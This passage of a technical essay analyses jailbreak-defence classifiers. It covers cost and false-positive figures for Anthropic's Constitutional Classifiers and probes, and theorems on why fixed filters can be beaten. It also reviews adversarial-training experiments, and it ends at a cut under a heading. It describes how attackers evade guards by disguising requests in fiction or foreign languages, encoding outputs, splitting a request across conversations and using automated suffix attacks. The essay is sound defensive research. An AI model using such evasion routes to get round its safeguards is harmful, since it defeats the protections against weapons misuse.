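Here $N$ and $M$ are the lengths of the prompt and the answer, $c$ is the classifier's price per input token, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the guarded model's prices per input and output token. If $c$ is $0.80 per million tokens, $p_{\text{in}}$ is $3 and $p_{\text{out}}$ is $15, the formula gives 23.8%, very close to the published figure. About 97% of the added cost comes from the input classifier, because prompts are about 32 times as long as answers.

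The earlier prototype was so expensive because Sharma and colleagues had built its classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model that they guarded. With $c$ at $3, the formula gives an overhead of about 89%. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) likewise warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that monitoring every exchange with a comparably capable LLM could double the cost. Switching the classifiers to the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore removed most of the prototype's overhead.

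### How the successor became cheaper

The successor system of January 2026 reduced compute use much further. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, including their own version of the first generation, and reported each design's compute use relative to that version.

| Design | Compute cost of the guard (first generation = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
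| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

A value of 100 is the cost of the first-generation guard, which was only a fraction of the cost of the guarded model. It does not mean that the guard doubles the cost of the service.

The exchange classifier first scores the prompt alone. As the LLM writes its answer, the classifier scores each new batch of tokens together with the prompt. It keeps its earlier computations in memory, so it doesn't reprocess the prompt for every batch. The extra 50% comes from checking the answers with a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5 instead of a smaller one.

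#### The two-stage cascade

In the cascade, a small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Only the larger classifier can block an exchange, so a false alarm in the first stage uses some extra compute but does not cause a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues could therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

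The first classifier uses about a third as much compute per request as the second, and about 10% of traffic reaches the second. If running the second on all traffic would use 1 unit of compute, the cascade uses about $0.33+0.10=0.43$ units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the published share.

The whole cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, mainly because a newer base model and more efficient software had already cut the second-stage classifier's compute by a factor of three. Routing accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

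An attack that gets a low score in the first stage of a cascade never reaches the stronger classifier, so the first stage must be hard to fool as well as use little compute.

#### The linear probe

The first stage of the final design is a linear probe. For each token $t$, the probe computes a weighted sum of the guarded LLM's activations $a_t$ from all layers, $z_t=v\cdot a_t+b$, where $v$ holds the learned weights and $b$ is a bias. During training, the probe averages $z_t$ over 16 consecutive tokens to get $\bar z_t$, so one odd token is less likely to stop an answer.

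As with the earlier output guard, each training label describes a whole exchange, which causes a problem when two conversations share a harmless opening and only one of them later turns harmful. An ordinary loss would push the score of the opening towards 0.5, because the same words have the label "harmful" in one conversation and "harmless" in the other. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each position by

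$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

If $\bar z$ is $-3$ in the opening and $+3$ in a later harmful passage, the opening gets about 0.25% of the weight, so the probe can score it as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless conversation, the same formula puts most of the weight on the passage that looks most harmful, which is the one most likely to cause a wrongful block. This loss worked best for probes of all those they tried, including the gradual shift towards the highest score that Sharma and colleagues had used.

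Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two results before deciding:

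$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives $-1$, the combined value is 0.65, equivalent to a score of about 0.66. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On a collection of past attacks, their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the resulting overhead is roughly 1% of the compute for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This fits the earlier figures, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. But Opus was a large model, and the same guard would add a larger percentage to the compute of a smaller one.

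#### Why adversarial training did not produce the saving

These savings came from smaller models, routing, more efficient software and reused activations. The exchange classifier is the clearest example of how much design matters. Cunningham and colleagues applied their existing type of input classifier to whole exchanges, without special training. Compute rose by 50%, and testers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per query because the classifier had access to more of the conversation.

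Adversarial training may still have helped indirectly by making a low-compute first stage reliable enough to use. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about a quarter of the same synthetic data and found that more examples did not improve it. But all four designs used this kind of training data, so the comparison cannot show how well a cascade would work without it.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as LLM classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also built a cascade in which the probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and an LLM judges the cases in between. This cascade made fewer weighted errors than the LLM alone at about one-fiftieth of its cost, although the error bars were wide.

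The probes were less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of input. Those trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and training on long prompts raised the training cost more than tenfold. A new probe design solved much of the length problem, but none of the techniques greatly reduced the success of attackers who adapted to the probe. The probes' low running cost is therefore not evidence that they are hard to attack.

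### How often the classifiers block harmless requests

The first-generation prototype, which Sharma and colleagues deliberately built to favour robustness over usability, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. With the improved method and the same rules, the figure fell to about 1.74%. The improved version also did better against a sample of the attacks from the prototype's test, though nobody had designed those attacks to beat the improved version.

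The 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals that Anthropic publicised was for the narrower classifiers, which covered only chemical weapons. It amounts to about 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000, and Anthropic's web post on the first generation says it was not statistically significant.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the final successor system in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without affecting users. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, it flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. The paper's table lists a first-generation refusal rate of 0.073%, which would make the drop 32%. The final system also refused more traffic than either the exchange classifier or the two-stage cascade.

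Both baselines were measured, but on different systems. The 0.38-point figure came from chemical weapons classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 0.073% figure came from a rebuilt system that covered all CBRN weapons and guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. Sharma and colleagues set thresholds that allowed false positive rates of up to 5% on single-message WildChat conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues aimed for 0.1%. The stricter limit probably explains much of the difference between the baselines. The smaller improvement, from 0.073% to 0.050%, is the better guide to what the new designs achieved, although the traffic and the guarded models still differed.

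Anthropic's summary also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as a flag rate, so the false positive rate should be slightly lower.

An average block rate over all traffic can hide a much higher rate for some users. Sharma and colleagues ran their classifiers on 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. Claude refused 3.6% on its own, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers also blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. Working chemists could therefore find the classifiers a serious nuisance even though most users never notice them.

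### Harmless blocks for each harmful one

Even a very low false positive rate can produce many more wrongful blocks than correct ones when harmful requests are rare. With $\pi$ for the share of requests that are harmful, $f$ for the false positive rate and $d$ for the share of harmful requests that the guard catches,

$$\frac{\text{harmless requests blocked}}{\text{harmful requests blocked}}=\frac{f(1-\pi)}{d\,\pi}$$

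Suppose a service gets 10 million requests a day, and its guard catches 90% of the harmful ones. Both figures are assumptions, as are the shares of harmful requests. The false positive rates are the published 0.05% and 0.38%, treated here as if they applied only to harmless requests.

| Harmful requests | Harmful requests blocked per day | Harmless blocks for each harmful one, $f=0.05\%$ | Harmless blocks for each harmful one, $f=0.38\%$ |
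|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 5.6 | 42 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 56 | 422 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 | 556 | 4,222 |

At the lower rate, the guard blocks about 5,000 harmless requests a day in every row. The ratio changes because the number of harmful requests changes.

Better detection does little to improve this ratio of harmless to harmful requests blocked. If adversarial training raised the catch rate from 45% to 90% without changing the false positive rate, the ratio would halve. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would reduce it tenfold. A high ratio may still be acceptable if each harmful request could help someone to kill many people, but it would be much harder to justify for a guard that looks for mild insults.

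The low flag rate also suggests that little real traffic is harmful. If the final successor catches 90% of harmful requests, at most about 0.056% of traffic can be harmful, because otherwise the correct blocks alone would exceed the 0.05% flag rate. This limit doesn't cover attacks that the guard misses more often.

### Does the training or the threshold cause false positives?

Operators usually reset a safety classifier's threshold after retraining it, so comparing refusals before and after training mixes the effects of the new scores and the new threshold. To separate them, researchers can fix the false positive rate and compare how many attacks each version catches, or fix the number of attacks caught and compare how many harmless requests each version blocks.

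Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers at the same limits on false positives, set using calibration data. The classifiers generally caught more attacks when they trained on more data or on more kinds of rewriting. The extra training data contained ordinary examples as well as disguised ones, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of adversarial examples.

They also compared classifiers of different sizes, all at 20% robustness. Larger classifiers generally blocked fewer harmless chemistry questions, which suggests that some false positives occur because small models have learned too little chemistry. But 20% is low, and the pattern might differ for a classifier that catches nearly every attack.

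*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) tests this more directly by comparing guards before and after adversarial training. The researchers set limits in advance on how much wrongful blocks could increase. Most of the measured changes stayed within those limits, but in one training run, wrongful blocks on a set of difficult harmless prompts rose by 2.75 percentage points, above the limit of 2. The confidence intervals were also wider than the limits, so the study cannot rule out a larger increase. A separate detector for the same attacks did much worse, flagging 54.8% of a set of harmless structured texts.

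The evidence for a trade-off is stronger for chat models. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of one model with different settings. Larger changes to the embeddings generally made the model more robust but lowered its score on exam questions, and the most robust versions were almost useless. Earlier theoretical and experimental work had found similar trade-offs. A chat model has no separate threshold that the operator can reset after training, so any loss of usefulness has to appear in its behaviour.

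Resetting a guard's threshold can keep its overall false positive rate constant even if training makes the guard worse for one group of requests. Cunningham and colleagues fixed the refusal rate on WildChat, so any harm from training would appear there as missed attacks, not extra refusals. Harmless requests on specialist subjects could still be refused more often, because they make up a small part of WildChat. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, despite having the same refusal rate on WildChat.

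The published results therefore do not show that adversarial training must raise false positives on ordinary traffic. The threshold has a large and direct effect on the false positive rate, and the harmless examples in the training data also affect it. It is less clear how much adversarial training hinders chemists, security researchers and others whose legitimate work resembles the forbidden material.

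### The labour of testing

A serious evaluation can take thousands of hours of human work. For the prototype's two-month test, Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications, invited 405 people and counted 183 as active. They estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on attacks (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The programme offered up to $15,000 per report and paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys about working time.

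That comes to about $20 an hour, or between $13 and $29 across the confidence interval. This rate is a poor estimate of the labour's value, because prizes leave most of the risk with the testers. At an assumed professional rate of $100 an hour, the same hours would have cost $472,000. The prize total also excludes the cost of the staff who selected participants, ran the system and dealt with 113 reports.

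Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 cost even less per hour. According to Anthropic's web post, the company paid $55,000 in total to the four successful entrants and nothing to the other 335 participants. That is about $15 for each of the roughly 3,700 hours that all participants spent.

For the successor, Cunningham and colleagues offered maximum prizes of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. They later increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks, reduced those for narrower attacks and added 5% for each especially detailed answer. Testing the final design took an estimated 1,736 hours, which would cost about $174,000 at the same assumed rate of $100 an hour.

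Each of the four designs needed its own round of human testing. Cunningham and colleagues recommend repeating human tests regularly, because developers who rely only on automated tests can end up with a guard that does well on a limited set of cases. At the assumed rates, one round of human testing for the final design would cost about 45 times as much as all the GPU time Xhonneux and colleagues used.

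## Theory: why a fixed classifier is hard to make unbeatable

Failed attacks cannot prove that a guard is unbeatable, so a developer would need a mathematical proof to claim that. Most known theorems suggest instead that guards can be beaten, but they rest on assumptions that real guards and real attackers only partly meet.

### The advantage of moving second

Suppose a developer can choose between two versions of a guard. Version A catches harmful requests disguised as fiction but misses those written in Finnish, and version B does the reverse. The loss is 1 if the attack gets through and 0 if the guard blocks it.

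| | Attacker uses fiction | Attacker uses Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| Developer uses version A | 0 | 1 |
| Developer uses version B | 1 | 0 |

If the attacker has to commit to a disguise first, the developer picks the version that catches it, and the loss is 0. If the developer commits first, the attacker picks the other disguise, and the loss is 1. In general, for any set of classifiers $\theta$ and attacks $a$,

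$$\max_{a}\min_{\theta} L(\theta,a)\;\le\;\min_{\theta}\max_{a} L(\theta,a)$$

The attacker commits first on the left side, and the developer commits first on the right. The inequality always holds because, for any attack $a'$ and any classifier $\theta'$, the developer's best reply to $a'$ gives a loss of at most $L(\theta',a')$, and the attacker's best reply to $\theta'$ gives a loss of at least $L(\theta',a')$. So each side does at least as well choosing second as choosing first.

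The formula of Mądry and colleagues is the right-hand side, so adversarial training is already a strategy for the player who moves first. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) proves that it is the best such strategy for small bounded changes to the input. Moving first is still a disadvantage, and a fixed classifier cannot avoid it.

If the developer tosses a coin to choose between versions, the expected loss in the table falls from 1 to 0.5, provided the attacker can't see how the coin landed. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) give a similar example in which each of two fixed classifiers is wrong 100% of the time under attack, but choosing between them by coin toss reduces this to 75%. They also prove that, under mild conditions, allowing the classifier to be random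 closes the gap between the two sides of the inequality.

The loss can be above zero even when the gap is zero, as the 75% shows. A chatbot user can also try again. If the guard tosses a new coin for every request, a user who tries the same disguise ten times has a 99.9% chance of getting through at least once. If it tosses one coin per user, the user only has to switch disguises.

The inequality also does not prove that a fixed classifier must lose. If the developer had a version C that caught both disguises, the loss would be 0 whichever side moved first. Moving second helps the attacker only if every classifier the developer can build has some weakness, so the argument needs a reason to expect weaknesses to persist.

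### Accuracy against robustness

One reason may be that the cues that make a classifier accurate on ordinary inputs are also the easiest for an attacker to fake. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a simple mathematical model in which this must happen.

Each input in the model has a label, $+1$ or $-1$, and two kinds of feature. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. The other $d$ features are weak: each is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted slightly, by $\eta$, towards the label. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, a single weak feature identifies the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the same shift is three standard deviations, and the average identifies the label 99.87% of the time.

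An attacker who can shift every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06, can make each weak feature lean as far towards the wrong label as it did towards the right one. The average of the weak features is then right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
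| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Any classifier that is right 99% of the time | 99% | at most 19% |
| Any classifier that is right 96% of the time | 96% | at most 76% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

The middle rows come from a theorem. A classifier with an error rate of $\delta$ on ordinary inputs has an accuracy under attack of at most

$$\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,\delta = 19\,\delta$$

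To exceed 95% accuracy, a classifier has to be right on some of the inputs whose strong feature is wrong, and it can only do that by relying on the weak features. The attacker can make any input whose strong feature is correct look exactly like one of those inputs. Inputs with a correct strong feature are 19 times as common, so for each input with a wrong strong feature that the classifier gets right, the attacker can make it misclassify 19 others.

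For a guard, the strong feature might be what a request asks for, and the weak features might be its typical wording, length and tone. As a guard, the robust classifier in the last row would block 5% of harmless requests, which few operators would accept. Cunningham and colleagues set their exchange classifier to block 0.1%.

The same paper also contains a good argument for adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in a slightly different version of this model, a standard training method produces a classifier that is right less than 1% of the time under attack, while adversarial training produces the robust classifier.

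How much of this applies to text depends on whether an accurate and robust classifier exists. The theoretical model is constructed so that none does. In real conversations, an expert who reads carefully might recognise nearly every request for weapon-making steps, however it is disguised, and then no trade-off would be necessary. Tsipras and colleagues reply that trained models may still get much of their accuracy from fragile features, even where better ones exist. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes such features as shortcuts and proposes that models rely on causes instead. For guards, this would mean judging the request and ignoring its disguise. I think this is right in principle, but it restates the goal more than it supplies a method.

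### Robust learning can need more data

A robust classifier may exist and still be hard to learn. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two clouds of points, one per label, in a space of $d$ dimensions. They set the spread of the clouds so that a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier that errs at most 1% of the time. If an attacker may shift each coordinate by up to a constant $\varepsilon$, the number of examples needed grows roughly as $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, going from 10,000 dimensions to a million therefore multiplies that number by about ten.

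A classifier learned from one example is slightly off in every coordinate. On an ordinary input these small errors mostly cancel out, but an attacker can push every coordinate in the direction of its error, so they add up. More examples shrink the errors. No algorithm can reduce the number of examples needed to resist the attack by more than a factor of about $\log d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. With fewer examples than that, the error under attack stays close to the 50% expected from guessing.

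Experiments with images fit the theory. On CIFAR10, an adversarially trained network withstood attacks on almost all its training images but on only 47% of new ones, even though it classified about 87% of unaltered new images correctly.

But the number of extra examples needed depends on the data. In a second model, where every feature of an unaltered input is $+1$ or $-1$, Schmidt and colleagues found that rounding each altered value to the nearer of the two removes the need for extra examples. It is unclear which model, if either, text resembles.

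Developers may not have to label all the extra data. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into two parts: how often the classifier is wrong on the original input, and how often a small change alters its answer. Developers can measure the second part without knowing the right answer. A company with a large chat service, or with LLMs that write training examples from rules, has plenty of text it can use for this, so the data requirement in Schmidt's theorem looks to me like an added expense that doesn't make robustness impossible.

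In Tsipras's model, however, the conflict persists even with unlimited data. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that in some simple models, extra data widens the gap between robust and ordinary classifiers on unaltered inputs.

### Blocking whatever looks like an attack

A developer could instead have the guard refuse any input that looks tampered with, whatever the request, but Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting such inputs is only slightly easier than classifying them correctly.

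Tramèr's detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels the original input correctly and, for every altered version within that distance, either rejects it or labels it correctly. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$:

1. Run the detector. If it gives a label, use that label.
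2. If it rejects the input, search everything within $\varepsilon/2$ for an input that it accepts, and use the label of that one.

The altered input is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the original, and the accepted input is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the altered one, so the accepted input is within $\varepsilon$ of the original, where the detector never gives a wrong label. The search always finds an input that the detector accepts, because the original is within range. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

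In practice the search would take far too long, but the theorem is useful for checking published claims. Tramèr applied it to 14 image detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any researchers knew how to build. One detector's claimed accuracy of 75% implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at half the distance, where the best existing classifier reached 30%. Most of the developers had tested their detectors with fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke some of the detectors.

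The proof needs a measure of distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance between two inputs is never more than the distance through a third. Counts of changed characters have this property, but there is no agreed measure of how far a jailbreak is from a plain request, so the theorem does not directly cover safety classifiers for text. I would still be suspicious of a jailbreak detector with near-perfect results on a fixed list of attacks, for the same reason that those 12 were suspect.

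### Limits on filters

Two groups of theorems deal specifically with filters around LLMs. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) proves limits that hold however powerful the filter is.

Glukhov and colleagues start from Rice's theorem, a classical result in computer science. It shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has some particular property. If a policy forbids programs because of what they do, no guard can classify every program correctly. Strictly, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, as the researchers acknowledge. It also doesn't rule out a guard that is right about nearly every program people actually send.

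Their own theorem concerns guards that read only the LLM's output. If the LLM can apply any reversible code and the user may know how to reverse it, any harmless-looking output might be a harmful text in code. To block every harmful text, coded or not, a guard has to block every output or none.

In the worst case, this would severely undermine an output classifier, but only if the guard does not know what the user asked for. Glukhov and colleagues say that their theorem does not cover guards that examine input and output together, and that they did not consider methods that read the LLM's internal activations. Anthropic's later system uses both approaches.

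Another of their arguments does apply to that system. A user can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them afterwards, so a guard that checks one conversation at a time never receives all the pieces together. The user has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together, so this helps an expert more than the novice whom Sharma and colleagues worry about most.

#### Filters weaker than the LLM

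Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, rely on the filter having less computing power than the LLM. Their main theorem assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a long, fixed time to solve, even with many computers.

In a toy version, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 at each step. The answer is 16. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so ten computers are no faster than one. But someone who knows that $77=7\times 11$ has a shortcut. Ten squarings give $2^{1024}$, and the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every $(7-1)(11-1)=60$ steps. Since 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, the answer is $2^4=16$. Real puzzles use numbers too large for anyone to factor and far more squarings. Cryptographers believe that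 solvers have no faster route, but nobody has proved it.

Given such puzzles, the theorem is roughly that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is an LLM and a source of harmful prompts such that no prompt filter that runs much faster than the LLM can tell the two sources apart. The harmful request is hidden in a puzzle that looks like ordinary variation in wording, and the LLM runs long enough to solve it while the filter does not.

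Ball and colleagues also prove that, for any LLM, there is another LLM and a standard of harm for which no efficient output filter can recognise the harmful answers, even if the filter sees the prompt and runs for longer than the LLM. The theorem covers exchange classifiers, but its standard of harm is artificial because it depends on a hidden puzzle. Weapon instructions have to be readable to help a novice, and Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

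The LLM in the main theorem has to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds inside. Ball and colleagues admit that this behaviour is contrived, but they answer that flaws which once looked artificial have led to real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million in an attack on Ethereum contracts in 2016. That is a fair reason to take the theorem seriously, but it does not support their broad conclusion that external filters cannot make an LLM safe. They prove that some LLMs defeat every fast prompt filter, and a particular company's LLM may not be one of them.

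A milder, more realistic version of the problem occurs when the LLM can interpret a language or encoding that its guard cannot. A guard as capable as the LLM would avoid this, but running one takes a lot of compute, as Anthropic found with its prototype. A linear probe might avoid it with less compute, because it uses the LLM's internal activations, which already reflect the LLM's interpretation of the text. The theorem does not apply to probes, but that does not prove they are safe.

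### Diminishing returns as a coverage problem

None of these theorems describes how protection grows as a developer trains on more attacks. In a simple model, attacks fall into types, and training on one example of a type is enough for the guard to block every attack of that type. The guard is then vulnerable only to types that nobody has logged.

Here is an invented log of 200 successful attacks.

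| How often a type appears in the log | Number of types | Number of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 15 times or more | 5 | 170 |
| 3 times | 4 | 12 |
| Twice | 4 | 8 |
| Once | 10 | 10 |

The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next attack will be of an unseen type:

$$\frac{\text{number of types seen exactly once}}{\text{number of attacks in the log}}=\frac{10}{200}=5\%$$

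Attack types that appear only once in the log suggest that other rare types haven't appeared yet. If the estimated chance that the next attack is a new type is 5%, the developer has to collect about 20 more attacks to find one. If the log grows to 2,000 attacks and still has ten types that appear once, the estimate falls to 0.5%, and finding each new type takes about 200 attacks.

The slowdown comes from the rare types. If type $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of all attacks, the expected unseen share after $n$ attacks is

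$$U(n)=\sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)^n$$

A type of attack that makes up 10% of all attacks is almost certain to appear in the first 200 the developer collects. For a type that makes up 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 attacks to have a 95% chance of seeing it once, and for 0.01%, about 30,000. The developer therefore has to collect ten times as many attacks to find a type that is a tenth as common.

The 5% applies only if the next attack comes from the same source as the log, and an attacker looking for gaps does not choose attacks that way. Suppose 30 unseen types together make up that 5%. On average, an attacker who picks types as often as they occur in the log's source needs 20 attempts to get through, while one who tries each of the 53 types once, in random order, needs fewer than two. Once an attack works, the attacker can keep using the same type.

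Good-Turing also gives no count of the unseen types. The missing 5% could be one type or five hundred.

Both of my assumptions could be wrong, and the errors could run in opposite directions. The model assumes that attackers can use any unseen type, but they have to think of it first, and rare types may be rare because they are hard to invent. The model also assumes that the guard memorises types one by one. If training on attacks framed as fiction or written in Finnish teaches it to recognise the underlying request, it will also block types that nobody has logged, and coverage will grow much faster than the log. On the other hand, one example may not be enough to block even its own type. We can only find out which effect is larger by measuring scaling curves.

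### Why a gap need not be cheap to find

Proving that successful attacks exist doesn't establish how much work it takes to find one. If one in $10^{30}$ of the roughly $10^{90}$ possible 20-token endings for a prompt fooled a guard, there would be $10^{60}$ successful attacks, but someone guessing at random would have practically no chance of finding one. Real attackers search far more cleverly, but the work they need depends on the guard and the attacker, and these proofs don't determine it.

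Defenders can also restrict the attacker's search. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem, by limiting access and monitoring users. If the operator closes an account after five blocked requests, the earlier attacker, whose attempts each have a 1% chance of success, has about a 4.9% chance of succeeding with each account and needs around 20 accounts on average. How much this hinders the attacker depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

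Hiding the classifier's scores can have a larger effect. Suppose a lock has ten switches, each either up or down. If a light shows when a switch is in the right position, ten tests are enough to open the lock. If nothing happens until all ten are right, it can take 1,024. An attacker who sees only "blocked" or "allowed" is closer to the second case. But hiding the scores protects less than this suggests, because an attacker can practise on a similar classifier. In Tsipras's model, changes that fool one classifier also fool others trained on separate samples of the same data.

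Finally, the developer can replace the classifier, which limits how long an attack keeps working. If an attack takes 40 hours to find and then works on 400 requests, the attacker spends six minutes per answer. If the developer notices and blocks it after ten requests, the attacker spends four hours per answer. This assumes that the update stops the attack and that the attacker has to start from scratch.

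## Experiments on how much robustness more training buys

Researchers measure how much robustness adversarial training adds by varying the amount of training and recording how hard the classifier is to attack. Most of the experiments described here date from before 2025, and some used images or board games instead of text.

### Timing human attackers

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research built a classifier with 304 million weights to filter the output of a story-writing model. The model reads three sentences of a story and proposes a fourth. The classifier has to reject the proposed sentence if any character gets hurt in it.

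The researchers trained the first version on 166,210 labelled excerpts from fan fiction. They then attacked the classifier and retrained it in three rounds. Contractors wrote 1,492 deceptive texts by hand, GPT-3 (an early LLM) produced 12,514 paraphrases of such texts, and contractors wrote another 4,904 using a tool. The tool highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements. Each adversarial text replaced an ordinary one, so the training set stayed the same size and the gain could not have come from extra data.

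| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injurious texts missed in an ordinary test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless texts blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The training roughly doubled the cost of an attack. Without the tool, the cost rose by a factor of 2.2 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). The ordinary test did not detect this improvement because it used texts that nobody had selected to fool the classifier, and the classifier already missed very few of those.

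Texts that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions. Most of the remaining weaknesses therefore predated the training.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring $C_1/C_0$ directly, but its conditions were unlike those of a commercial guard. The finished filter used a threshold of about 0.002 and blocked a quarter of harmless texts. That does little damage when a story model can propose another sentence, but chatbot users would not put up with it. The contractors' tool also counted a text as a failure once its score fell below 0.05, a much easier target than 0.002.

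The result also depends on who attacks. Against the later versions, contractors tended to find borderline cases, such as a sentence that only implied someone had died. Members of the research team used the same tool with different strategies and found more blatant failures. The cost of finding a failure was also low to begin with. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, the training raised it from about $33 to $73.

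### Attack compute against training compute

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) automated the attacks, which let them plot whole curves. They turned language models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion weights into classifiers for up to six tasks, including spam detection, judging film reviews and deciding which of two chatbot conversations was less harmful. The attacks added a short string of tokens to each text.

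Before adversarial training, larger classifiers were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the main attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and a model with 12 billion weights less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights did worse than one with 124 million.

The attacker's compute had a much more regular effect. If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ is the compute spent on the attack, the lines that Howe and colleagues fitted have the form

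$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the classifier and the task. Doubling the compute multiplies the odds of success by $2^a$. If $a=1$, an attacker who succeeds 2% of the time reaches about 3.9% by doubling the compute and 7.5% by doubling it again. Under this formula, there is no budget beyond which further spending stops helping, though the experiments cover only a limited range.

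#### What the training achieved

In each round of adversarial training, a program attacked the current classifier to produce 200 new examples. The classifier then trained on 1,000 texts, a mix of new attacks, old attacks and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. More rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved.

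On spam, adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the compute of pretraining (the initial training of the language model) cut an attack's success rate from half to less than 10%. The attack used a millionth of the pretraining compute on each text. For a model with 11.6 billion weights, that is about 35 minutes of adversarial training and 3.5 minutes per attacked text, on a GPU that performs $10^{14}$ operations a second. The developer trains the model once, while this kind of attack starts afresh with every text, so anyone who attacks more than ten texts uses more compute than the developer did.

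Increasing compute on both sides favours the attacker. Howe and colleagues plotted the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate against the compute used for adversarial training, on logarithmic axes. The slope was below 1 at every model size, so when the developer doubles the training compute, the attacker needs less than twice as much compute to keep the same success rate. The slope was even lower when the attacks differed from those used in training.

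Howe and colleagues suggest that a more efficient way to find training examples, such as the embedding search of Xhonneux and colleagues, might change these slopes. But a method that cut compute by the same percentage at every scale would shift the whole curve sideways without changing its slope. The slope would improve only if that percentage grew with the amount of training.

#### The long-run forecast

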